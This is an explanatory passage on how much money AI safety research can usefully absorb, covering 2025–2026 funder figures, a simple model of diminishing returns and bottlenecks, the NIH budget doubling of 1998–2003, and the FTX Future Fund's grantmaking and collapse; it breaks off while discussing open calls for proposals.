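# Large-scale funding for AI safety: how much money the field can use, and when more stops helping

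## What it means for a research field to absorb money

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, whether through misuse or through behavior its developers never intended. Technical researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, try to work out what happens inside them, and look for training methods that make them dependable. Others work on law, standards and international agreements.

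The AI safety field had very little money until recently. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the effective altruism movement, put worldwide spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. The philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the 2020 figure was between $10 million and $50 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which collects these early figures, puts the largest donor's spending in 2023 at only about $46 million. That donor expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and the founders and staff of the AI company Anthropic have pledged shares that could bring in far more. How much money the field can use was a question with little practical importance ten years ago, but it now matters to funding decisions.

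### Who pays, and how much

Foundations and individual donors supply most of the money that anyone has managed to count. The largest by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in late 2025 and mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The best current picture comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars:

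| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Sum of the rows | about 566 | about 1,850 |

The sums are a little too high because some funders pass money through others, so some of it is counted more than once. Several rows are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has published no list of its AI safety grants, and Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has taken down.

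A bigger problem is that money committed in a year isn't necessarily spent that year. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (roughly, training people and starting organisations). Some of the biggest grants cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, $68 million over three. So the field could accept $1.85 billion in commitments in 2026 and spend far less than that during the year.

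AI companies pay for a good deal of safety research themselves, and none of that appears in the table. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated what each company's safety team would cost as a nonprofit by multiplying its size by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover taxes, offices, computing and other expenses. The total for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm, Conjecture, was about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The team sizes it used (5 to 20 people at OpenAI, 10 to 40 at Anthropic) now look far too small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*.

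The older estimate used a figure of $600,000 a year per person for OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate, 373 people would cost about $224 million a year. That is seven times the older total and probably still too low, since the companies spend more on computing than the nonprofits whose accounts supplied the multiplier. But the headcount depends on a loose definition of who works on safety. About 200 of the 373 work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, and it is not clear that "safety" means the same job at both companies. Counting publications instead doesn't solve the problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses this method, and opens with a warning that the link between publication counts and real effort is dubious.

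Government funding is even harder to estimate. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, and several other countries have since set up safety institutes or research programmes. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of how the field's research directions began, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and counts about another $268 million of venture capital in safety startups. Coefficient Giving's growth since then may well have put philanthropy back ahead. For universities, the estimates in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* run from $220,000 a year to $64 million, because definitions of AI safety spending differ. Many computer scientists work on making models robust or transparent, and whether their grants count depends on whether the definition requires work to be aimed at the dangers of advanced systems.

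Even the philanthropic total is uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 and estimates that this was about twenty times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for 2024, but Coefficient Giving's own commitments that year were only $168 million on the narrower definition. Either other donors gave a lot, or the comparison used a broad definition of AI safety and security. Manifund's database of grants, launched in August 2026, uses rough estimates wherever donors publish nothing (*Announcing Trace*). It itemises 9% of an estimated $47 million from one donor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

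Staff counts have the same gaps. An organisation-by-organisation count in September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. Some 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The count listed 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, a small fraction of Olson's number. It listed ten at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, but a member of the group replied that 18 was closer. It left out academics who study safety but don't belong to a safety organisation. It also overcounted in places. For example, it included 25 people at a Cambridge institute where, according to a researcher there, perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the relevant risks. Replacing the count's entries for the big companies with Olson's figure would raise the total to around 1,400.

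As a working estimate, the field had over a thousand full-time staff and more than half a billion dollars of philanthropic money in 2025. Companies spent another sum in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and governments contributed an unknown amount. Donors' commitments have since roughly tripled.

### Bars, floors and ceilings

Suppose a donor ranks every project in a field by the good it would do per dollar and funds them from the top down. The *marginal return* is the good done by the next dollar, rather than the average dollar, and it falls as the donor moves down the list. Eventually it reaches the *funding bar*, below which the donor would do more good by spending the money in another field or saving it to spend in this one a few years later. Coefficient Giving openly applies such a bar and expects to keep refusing "many proposals, even good ones" in order to concentrate on its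 most important bets.

A field's *absorptive capacity* is the most money it can spend in a year while every part of that money still meets the bar. The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the phrase in 1990 for a firm's ability to recognise and apply outside knowledge. Economists of foreign aid use it for the amount of aid a country can take before the returns fall too low. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, uses the term "room for more funding" for nearly the same idea applied to a single charity.

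A field's capacity depends partly on the donor, because the definition includes the donor's bar for funding. A donor with no better use for the money will have a low bar and find that the field has plenty of room, while one with excellent alternatives will find the same field nearly full. Two donors can therefore reach different estimates of its capacity even if they agree on everything happening within it.

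Nobody can observe absorptive capacity directly, so people estimate it from below or from above. The *floor* is the total cost of already identified work that meets the bar but lacks money. In a small 2026 grant round, for example, the initiative grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, an average of about $30,000 each. According to Manifund, the reviewers had endorsed 91. If all 33 winners were among the 91, and the other 58 wanted similar sums, then about $1.8 million of endorsed work went unfunded. Taking the reviewers' endorsement as the bar, that is a lower bound on how much more the round could have used, because it leaves out projects that nobody has proposed yet, which in a young field may be most of the projects worth having.

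The *realistic ceiling* is the most money a field could use above the bar in a given year if its people and organisations grow as fast as is credible. Estimating it means forecasting things such as how quickly researchers can train and founders can start organisations.

A *need-based target* is the amount that the size of the risk would justify spending, whether or not the field could use it. For example, one might argue that if AI is at least as dangerous as climate change, it deserves at least as much philanthropy, which would mean $9 billion or more a year. That could be right as a statement of priorities, but it doesn't show whether a field with a thousand-odd staff could turn $9 billion into useful work next year. A donor who took the target as the amount the field can absorb would badly overestimate what a donation could do. The opposite mistake, which is at least as tempting, is to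 conclude that the field can't use more money because existing donors can cover the current fundable proposals.

### What "stops helping" can mean

People who say that more money would stop helping may mean that the next dollar falls below the funding bar. That dollar would still do some good, but the donor has a better use for it.

Others say a field can't absorb more money if the next dollar would have no effect. For example, a laboratory might already pay its staff well, have all the computing it wants and be unable to find anyone else worth hiring. If it received another grant, it would put the money in the bank and carry on as before.

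Or they may mean that the next dollar does harm. For instance, a rush of grants could draw good researchers away from the teams that most need them, or pay for careless work that makes dangerous systems easier to build.

These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. When a funder turns down a good proposal, that is evidence that the funder has a bar, but not that the money would have been wasted, let alone done harm.

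### A worked example

A simple model shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose the benefit from a field grows with the logarithm of its yearly spending:

benefit = k × ln(spending)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that sets the scale. Under this rule every doubling of spending adds the same amount of benefit, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The marginal return is the slope of the curve:

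marginal return = k ÷ spending

Ten times the spending therefore cuts the marginal return to a tenth.

Suppose a field spends $0.2 billion a year, close to what Coefficient Giving committed in 2024, and a donor's funding bar is a tenth of today's marginal return. The donor can keep adding money until spending has risen tenfold, to $2 billion a year, because the marginal return will then have fallen tenfold and reached the bar. The constant k drops out, so the proportional increase in spending depends only on the ratio between today's return and the bar.

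It would be a mistake to hand over $2 billion tomorrow, though. The curve describes a field that has had time to hire, train and organise at each level of spending. Suppose that today's $0.2 billion is all the field can use well this year, and that its capacity grows by 50% a year. The realistic ceiling is then $0.3 billion next year, $0.45 billion the year after, and so on through roughly $0.68 billion, $1.0 billion and $1.5 billion, passing $2 billion during the sixth year. The general formula is

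years needed = ln(target ÷ today's capacity) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

and with a tenfold target and 50% growth it gives 2.30 ÷ 0.405, or about 5.7 years. A donor who offered $2 billion in each of the first six years would be offering $12 billion in all. The field could use about $4.2 billion of it.

The example also shows why the definitions use the next dollar instead of the average one. When spending reaches $2 billion, the last dollar just meets the bar, but the dollars added since $0.2 billion have on average done about two and a half times as much good as the bar requires. A donor who looked only at the average would keep giving, because the average doesn't fall to the bar until spending reaches about $7.4 billion a year. By then the last dollar does only about a quarter of the good it could do elsewhere. Most evaluations of grant programmes report something like an average, so donors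 who rely on them risk overspending in this way.

The model assumes that the donor funds the best projects first, that the bar and the curve stay the same from year to year, and that growth is steady. The tenfold gap between today's return and the bar is only illustrative; nobody has measured it for AI safety. The answer is also sensitive to the growth rate. A curve fitted to the number of technical safety staff from 2010 to 2025 rises by about 21% a year, and at that rate a tenfold expansion takes twelve years. If capacity doubled every year, it would take a little over three years.

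Donors' commitments roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, but I doubt anyone should rely too heavily on that as evidence that 50% is too cautious.

Part of the increase is money for later years. Part may go to higher costs per person. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and for salaries high enough to compete for top talent, so spending can rise much faster than the number of people working. A field that had been short of money for years could also absorb more before its own growth began to limit it. The tripling could therefore reflect fast-growing capacity or donors catching up with existing capacity.

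### Why returns might not be logarithmic

People reach for the logarithm because it is simple and because it captures the idea that donors take the best opportunities first. There is no law behind it. A more general rule lets the marginal return fall in proportion to spending raised to some power, which economists usually write as η (eta). The logarithmic case is η = 1. With a smaller η the field's list of good projects is long and returns fall slowly; with a larger one the good projects run out fast. Keeping the rest of the example as it was, the results are:

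| η | Spending at which returns hit the bar | Years to get there at 50% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $20 billion | 11.4 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | $2 billion | 5.7 |
| 2 | $0.63 billion | 2.8 |

So a modest disagreement about the shape of the curve changes the answer by a factor of thirty. For the first two years, though, the growth rate sets the limit in all three rows, so the donor can use the same amount of money whichever row is correct.

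Some work doesn't follow a smooth curve. An experiment that needs a large computing cluster yields nothing until someone can pay for the cluster, and then yields a lot, so the marginal return rises with spending up to that point. The curve can also shift. Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 that there were many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past, partly because better AI models had given safety researchers new tools and partly because AI progress had drawn in more qualified people. If that is right, the return on the next dollar can hold steady or rise as spending grows.

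The marginal return can also differ between donors. The same 2025 article claims that Coefficient Giving can typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Some of the reasons are specific to policy work. A conservative think tank benefits from having recognisably conservative funders, and many groups want only a minority of their budget to come from one source, so a dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. The article is an appeal for co-funders, so its estimate may be biased upward. The mechanism is still believable, and it means that a field can have little room for more money from its largest donor but still be able to use money from others.

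A logarithmic model also can't represent additional money that does nothing or does harm, because a logarithm's slope keeps shrinking but never reaches zero or turns negative. A donor can still use the model to estimate when the value of the next dollar falls below their bar for funding.

### Bottlenecks

All of this treats money as if it turned into research directly. In practice it has to buy people's time, computing, management and so on, and a *bottleneck* is whichever of these inputs is in shortest supply, which sets how much the field can do however much money there is. The extreme case is one in which the inputs cannot replace one another at all. Output then depends only on the scarcest:

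output = the smallest of (what the researchers could do, what the managers could support, what the grantmakers could oversee, …)

A *grantmaker* is a person who finds, judges and recommends projects for a donor to fund.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 60 managers who can each supervise ten of them, and enough grantmakers to oversee funding for 800. Only 600 researchers can work with proper support. Hiring another 200 researchers would not raise that number, and a donor who paid for them would conclude that more money no longer helped the field. Training 40 more managers instead would provide supervision for all 1,000, but the number of supported researchers would rise only to 800, because the grantmakers can't oversee funding for more. Half of the new managers would make no difference until the field had more grantmakers.

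The marginal return on a dollar in AI safety is zero or very high, depending on what the dollar buys. Anyone who draws a single curve of returns for the whole field is assuming that donors spend in the right proportions.

Real inputs can replace one another to some extent. A researcher with a large computing budget can run experiments that would otherwise take a team, and a good salary may attract an experienced manager from industry. But some inputs take much longer to develop than others. A laboratory can rent computing within days, while a new manager needs ten years to gain a decade of experience. This is why Coefficient Giving holds that money received now is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organisations "need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans".

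It is hard to tell which input is scarcest, partly because people see the shortage nearest to them. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main thing holding it back. *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers* makes the same case for the whole field, though it is also a recruitment notice for grantmakers. But Coefficient Giving's September post describes a field with more promising projects than people to work on them. Both shortages may be real, and adding grantmakers could still help for a while if part of their job is to find people for those projects.

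The same logic applies to the growth rate in the worked example. If the number of researchers doubles every year while the number of capable managers grows by 20%, the field grows quickly only until the managers are fully occupied. After that it grows by 20% a year, and a tenfold expansion takes more than twelve years.

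## The doubling of the US medical research budget, 1998 to 2003

Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which provides most government funding for medical research in the US. The growth then stopped, and within two years NIH grants were harder to win than before the doubling began.

Most of the agency's money goes to universities, hospitals and other outside institutions. Its standard award is the R01, which pays a scientist and a small team for several years' work on a project the scientist proposed. Most university biologists need one to run their own laboratory, and often need to renew it to get tenure.

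### More money, then more applicants

The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2023) puts the NIH budget at $13.7 billion in 1998 and $27.2 billion in 2003, with increases of 14% to 16% each year. The budget then grew slowly before falling in 2006. The table shows the part of the budget that NIH paid out as research grants, and counts from NIH (2006) for research project grants, the family of awards that includes the R01.

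| Fiscal year | Research grants ($ billion) | Applications | People applying | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 9.8 | 24,151 | 19,744 | 7,518 | 31.1% |
| 1999 | 11.2 | 26,408 | 21,249 | 8,556 | 32.4% |
| 2000 | 13.0 | 27,798 | 22,198 | 8,765 | 31.5% |
| 2001 | 14.9 | 28,368 | 22,584 | 9,098 | 32.1% |
| 2002 | 16.8 | 30,068 | 23,748 | 9,396 | 31.2% |
| 2003 | 18.8 | 34,710 | 26,583 | 10,393 | 29.9% |
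| 2004 | 19.6 | 40,861 | 30,221 | 10,052 | 24.6% |
| 2005 | 20.3 | 43,069 | 31,791 | 9,599 | 22.3% |

The success rate for grant applications barely changed while the budget was growing, then fell by more than seven percentage points in the next two years. Most of that fall came from a 24% rise in applications between 2003 and 2005. Awards dropped by 8% over the same period, which on its own would have lowered the success rate only to about 28%. Some scientists were applying more often, but most of the increase in applications came from new applicants.

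In 2005, about 22,500 people competed for an R01 grant, a third more than in 1998. NIH gave one to 6,052 of them, only 4% more than in 1998.

Much of the money went into bigger grants. The average annual budget of a typical grant rose from $247,000 in 1998 to $388,000 in 2009, according to a book chapter by the economist Paula Stephan, excerpted in The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012). Part of the increase came from inflation, and part came from universities charging more of their professors' salaries and graduate students' tuition to the grants, which raised the cost of a project without adding research.

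Established scientists also received most of the new awards. According to Stephan, the share of investigators holding more than one R01 rose from 22% to 29% during the doubling, while the number of first-time investigators grew by less than 10%.

### How growth turned into a shortage

Experienced scientists take years to train, so a laboratory that wins a larger grant hires trainees. *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, a study of the market for biomedical scientists, describes faculty taking on more graduate assistants and postdocs (researchers with new doctorates on temporary contracts). It cites an estimate by Blume-Kohout and Adhikari that assistantships grew roughly in proportion to universities' life-science research funding.

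Universities meanwhile planned for continued budget growth. They borrowed, put up buildings and hired scientists on "soft money", meaning the scientists had to cover their own salaries from grants. *NIH in the Post Doubling Era* (2006), by Elias Zerhouni, then the agency's director, cites a projection that institutions had committed $15 billion to new research facilities for 1998 to 2007, nearly four times as much per year as the $3.2 billion for 1990 to 1997.

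Buildings take years to construct and researchers take years to train, so the biggest surge in applications came just as the growth ended. Zerhouni expected more than 46,000 applications in 2006 from about 34,000 scientists. According to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, a study of biomedical postdocs, the field did not foresee how large the doubling would be or how soon it would end.

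A flat budget is also much harder on newcomers than it sounds, because NIH had already promised over 80% of its money to projects under way. Suppose a funder spends $100 million a year on four-year grants. A quarter of them end each year, so the funder can start new grants costing $25 million a year. The budget then grows by 15% a year for five years, to $201 million. In the fifth year, the funder can start $66 million of grants, using $40 million from expiring grants and $26 million of new money. In the sixth year, the budget stays at $201 million, and the only money available for new grants is the $42 million from grants that began in year two, so new grants fall by 36%.

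The actual drop was less steep. NIH's spending on research grants still grew by about 4% in each of 2004 and 2005, and in 2006 the agency cut existing awards by 2.35% to free some money for new ones.

Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen (2008), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, explain the effect on young scientists with the accelerator model, which economists developed for business investment. In this model, the number of new researchers a field hires depends more on how fast its funding is growing than on how large that funding is. For example, a group of 100 that loses five people a year must hire 20 to grow by 15%, but only five to stay the same size. Someone who began a doctorate when the group was hiring 20 may finish it when the group is hiring five.

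They also report that, after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research, the budget rose 66% and then fell 10.9% by 2007. That left the real budget nearly 50% larger in 2007 than in 1998, so their figures don't support their statement that the loss "largely undid" the doubling. But far more people were competing for the money by then. The real budget per applicant was about 23% above its 1998 level in 2003 and, using Zerhouni's forecast of 36,000 applicants, about 19% below it in 2007.

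Scientists responded to lower odds of funding by writing more proposals. The share of funded R01 proposals that had succeeded on the first attempt fell from 60% early in the decade to 30% by its end. As a result, scientists spent more time writing and reviewing applications.

The budget has never fully regained its 2003 buying power. Sekar and Angert (2026), in *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*, estimate that this year's budget is 10.3% below that peak, despite increases every year from 2016 to 2023.

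### How much of the money went into pay

Research spending is the number of researchers multiplied by what each one costs. If the number of researchers can't change, extra money can only raise the cost of each one. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, makes this his main argument against research subsidies that do nothing to train more scientists.

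Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) tested the idea by comparing survey data on scientists' pay with swings in federal research spending. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% relative to the size of the economy. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. If salaries were the only cost and all rose as much as physicists', 11% more spending would have bought about 4.5% more research.

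Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, because they count higher pay as more research. The higher salaries also raise costs for companies that get no government money.

Physicists in the 1980s may be a poor guide to biologists after 1998, though. The price index for biomedical research rose by 29% between 2000 and 2007, against 20% for consumer prices. The gap was modest, and many more people sought grants. Laboratories could recruit abroad, and Freeman and Van Reenen note that the number of postdocs grew fastest among those born overseas. Doctorates had followed a similar pattern earlier. By Romer's figures, the number of US citizens earning doctorates in science and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 between 1986 and 1995, while the number of non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000.

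The extra money brought many more junior researchers into biomedicine, but the number of permanent jobs could not grow as easily. A funder who looked only at how quickly laboratories filled their vacancies would have thought the field was absorbing the doubling very well.

### Whether the added research was as good

The number of papers published is a crude but available measure of research output. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a count in which US biomedical publications kept rising after 1999 at about their earlier pace, even though real spending was growing much faster than before. Papers per dollar therefore appear to have fallen, but the extra work may have been published years later or gone into fewer, better papers. A count made in 2007 can't rule out either possibility.

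The concentration of grants may be part of the reason. When a scientist who already has an R01 wins another, the gain to the field depends on how much more that scientist does with the money than the next applicant in line would have done. Myers and Tham, who study how science allocates its resources, point to growing evidence that the average marginal return to science is significant, and to a long line of research finding that some researchers go without resources for reasons unrelated to their productivity. If so, a funder could have lost a good deal by giving too much to the same people, even though the field as a whole could have put plenty of money to good use.

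A growing field may also have to take weaker people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the workforce doing research tripled. They infer ability from earnings because they can't observe it directly. People who left research for other graduate jobs had been earning less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin were less able than average.

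Taken at face value, the numbers imply that three times as many researchers, with average ability at 51% of its old level, supply only about one and a half times as much total ability. If the original third had remained as able as before, the newcomers would average roughly a quarter of their ability.

But in the model, this result comes mainly from the large rise in the number of people going to college, not from research funding. Apart from that rise, the sorting of graduates between research and other jobs slightly raised the average ability of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu also expect the effect to fade when research's share of the workforce stops growing.

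As supporting evidence, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) report in a supplement to their paper that inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s drew about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for year, technology and team size. They acknowledge that differences in experience could explain part of the gap. They also cite a study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato that is more relevant to a sudden expansion. It found that when Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes after 2002, the average IQ of entrants dropped substantially.

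That is decent evidence that quick expansion can lower the average newcomer's ability, but the newcomers may still have been worth funding. A researcher half as good as the existing average may meet a funder's standard, particularly in a field where the average researcher is very productive.

### The rise or the stop

The doubling also had benefits. NIH made 38% more awards in 2003 than in 1998, and 35% more people won them. Zerhouni argued that the expansion was opening up new fields of research, which is plausible but hard to check. He also pointed to a 63% fall in deaths from heart disease over 30 years, for about $110 of research spending per American. Most of those 30 years came before the doubling, so the figure supports medical research in general, not the doubling in particular.

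Some complaints about the doubling also concern problems it didn't cause. The average age at which scientists won their first R01 had been rising for decades, from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen say that the doubling did not create this problem, but did nothing to solve it.

Critics at the time also blamed NIH for moving money from scientists' own ideas to large centrally planned projects. The R01's share of research-grant spending did fall, from 61% in 1998 to 52% in 2005. Restoring that share would have increased R01 spending in 2005 by about $1.7 billion, or 16%. That would have helped, but the number of people applying for R01s had grown by a third.

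The timing suggests that the sudden end of growth was the main cause, since success rates held up through five years of rapid growth and collapsed when it ended. Freeman and Van Reenen also think the big problem with a surge comes when it is over. But the speed of the rise affected how bad the stop was. If the funder in the earlier example had doubled its budget over ten years and then stopped increasing it just as abruptly, new grants would have fallen by about 22% instead of 36%.

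Rapid growth is also disruptive in itself. Economists often assume that the disruption from expanding rises with the square of the number of people added in a year. Under that rule, adding 1,000 researchers in one year causes five times as much disruption as adding 200 a year for five years. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore favour gradual growth, but they allow that a sharp increase is sometimes better. The clearest case is an urgent problem, where delay does harm that their model leaves out.

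### What carries over to AI safety

NIH ran into trouble after its budget grew by about 15% a year. AI safety donors roughly tripled their commitments in a single year, though some of that money is for later years. A small field can grow faster in percentage terms, but multi-year grants still create the renewal problem. An organisation that hires on a two-year grant needs another when it ends, and if donors start many such grants in the same year, the renewal requests will arrive together.

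AI safety also depends on one funder about as heavily as biomedicine does. Coefficient Giving supplied around 70% of the donations in the 2025 table, and if it froze its budget, few grantees could make up the difference elsewhere. As in biomedicine, researchers take time to train. The lag is shorter for junior researchers, who can enter through fellowships lasting months, but learning to lead a team still takes years.

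Other parts of the story are specific to biomedicine. NIH could distribute billions of dollars among tens of thousands of established scientists, whereas AI safety has a little over a thousand people in total. Its donors can't rely on giving everyone a second grant, so they will reach the limits of the existing workforce sooner. However, AI safety also has few established researchers with long publication records who could crowd out newcomers.

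A tenured professor who loses a grant usually keeps the job and applies again, which helps keep the number of applicants high. Most AI safety organisations have no tenure, and their technical staff can often find well-paid work at AI companies. A sudden stop in funding would probably harm their careers less than the NIH freeze harmed those of postdocs, but it could harm the field more, because people who leave may not come back.

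Private donors have one clear advantage over Congress. NIH must spend each year's budget within that year, and nobody could promise its grantees how large the next one would be. A foundation can keep part of a windfall in reserve so that it can reduce grants gradually when new money stops arriving.

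## The FTX Future Fund and later open calls for proposals

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund tried to expand AI safety far more abruptly than Congress had expanded NIH. The foundation, funded mainly by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, opened in February, gave away $132 million by mid-June and collapsed in November. Only about $20 million of the $132 million went to AI. But the fund tried three ways of giving at the same time and published figures for each, so other donors can compare how much fundable work each one found.

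### The supposed surplus

Many people in effective altruism believed at the time that the movement had more money than it could use. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours guessed that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, give or take $10 billion, and were spending about $420 million a year. Committed money had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, faster than the number of active people. The charity called the gap a "funding overhang" and thought it was clearest in movement-building and in work on humanity's long-term future, which included AI safety.

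To illustrate the overhang, 80,000 Hours supposed that the movement had 7,500 people and that donors would employ 30% of them at $100,000 each, for a total of $225 million a year. A fortune of $50 billion could yield $1 billion a year indefinitely, which would leave $775 million a year unspent.

80,000 Hours called these numbers "semi-made-up", and the result depends heavily on them. About $16.5 billion of the committed money belonged to the founders of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and 80,000 Hours warned that the company could easily lose 80% of its value. Without the FTX money, and with each employee costing $300,000 instead of $100,000, the payroll would use up the whole yearly income and there would be no overhang. The calculation also leaves out spending on computing and on anyone outside the movement whom donors might hire.

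A more basic problem is that comparing a stock of money with a number of people doesn't show what the next dollar would do. The later post *Let's stop saying funding overhang* concedes this. Extra money had always been useful, and grants had never been easy to get. The change between 2015 and 2021 was in the funding bar, perhaps by a factor of five or ten. That matters a lot to someone choosing between earning money to donate and doing the work directly, but it doesn't mean the field had no use for more money.

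### Three ways to give money away quickly

At its launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it could give up to $1 billion. It had a staff of four, whose main aim for the year was to find out which methods of giving could work at a much larger scale.

The FTX Future Fund started with an open call that let anyone apply over three weeks. It published a long list of projects it wanted to see and promised to decide on most applications within 14 days.

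The second method was regranting, in which the fund gave trusted individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgement. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) argues that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. About 20 people tried it first, and by April there were more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff screened each proposed grant for possible harm and conflicts of interest but otherwise mostly deferred to the regrantor.

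The staff also made grants to projects they had come across themselves, as an ordinary foundation would. The June review by the FTX Future Fund (2022) allows a comparison:

| | Open call | Regranting | Staff-led grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 1,700 | no figure | none invited |
| Awards | 69 | 168 | 25 |
| Sum | $27 million | $31 million | $73 million |
| Average award | $390,000 | $185,000 | $2.9 million |
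| Awards for AI | 15 | 60 | 1 |
| Sum for AI | $5 million | $11 million | $5 million |
| Usual time to decide | two weeks | under 72 hours | no figure |

More than half the money went out through the most conventional method. The largest grants made this way included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, itself a grantmaker, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The staff expected other donors would have funded the best of these projects anyway and didn't think the method could grow enormously.

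The open call disappointed the Future Fund's staff. They had hoped to attract technology founders who sympathised with the fund's aims but had never worked on them, and few applied. Most of the interesting proposals came from people already in the field or the movement. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once, but the staff wanted projects that would start small and grow if they worked. The call also took about twice as much time as planned, largely because of the time spent on borderline cases. The staff thought their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour, and they had no plans for another call in the next few months.

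The Future Fund's staff liked regranting best. Most of the regrants went to opportunities they would not otherwise have heard of, and each dollar took less than half as much staff time as in the open call. That comparison leaves out the regrantors' own hours, so part of the saving came from moving the work to other people. A budget and a wide circle of acquaintances were also evidently not enough to give regrantors projects to fund, since about two and a half months into a six-month trial, more than half of them had made no grants and together they had used less than a third of the $100 million set aside for them.

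All of these were early judgements by the people who made the grants. The staff meant to review the regranting programme properly when the trial ended in the autumn.

### The collapse

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. The fund's staff resigned as the company failed. In a letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

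*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes what happened to some of the grantees. Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money, but he couldn't, and he left the day after that deadline.

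People who had already received their money risked having to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing, and FTX's new managers had two years to bring claims. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. Many planned to do nothing for the time being. Among larger organisations, Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several of the movement's projects, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*, and the research charity BERI returned everything it had received from FTX.

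Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited applications from stranded grantees working in its own areas. It gave $753,162 to help individuals change careers, and supported some organisations separately. One large donor could therefore reduce the harm from another's failure, but only for work it already wanted to support.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research training programme MATS, told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that everyone was getting their projects funded in the summer of 2022. Many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, and very few of them found jobs. Kidd thinks MATS, which took no FTX money, is one of the few projects from that period to have survived. Nobody can tell from the survivors how well the fund chose its projects, because many projects lost a major donor within months of starting when FTX collapsed, and that can end good projects too.

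### How an open call measures the floor

An open call is still the most direct way to estimate a field's floor. The funder collects proposals, decides which ones meet the bar, and subtracts what it can pay for:

floor = cost of all proposals that meet the bar − money awarded to them

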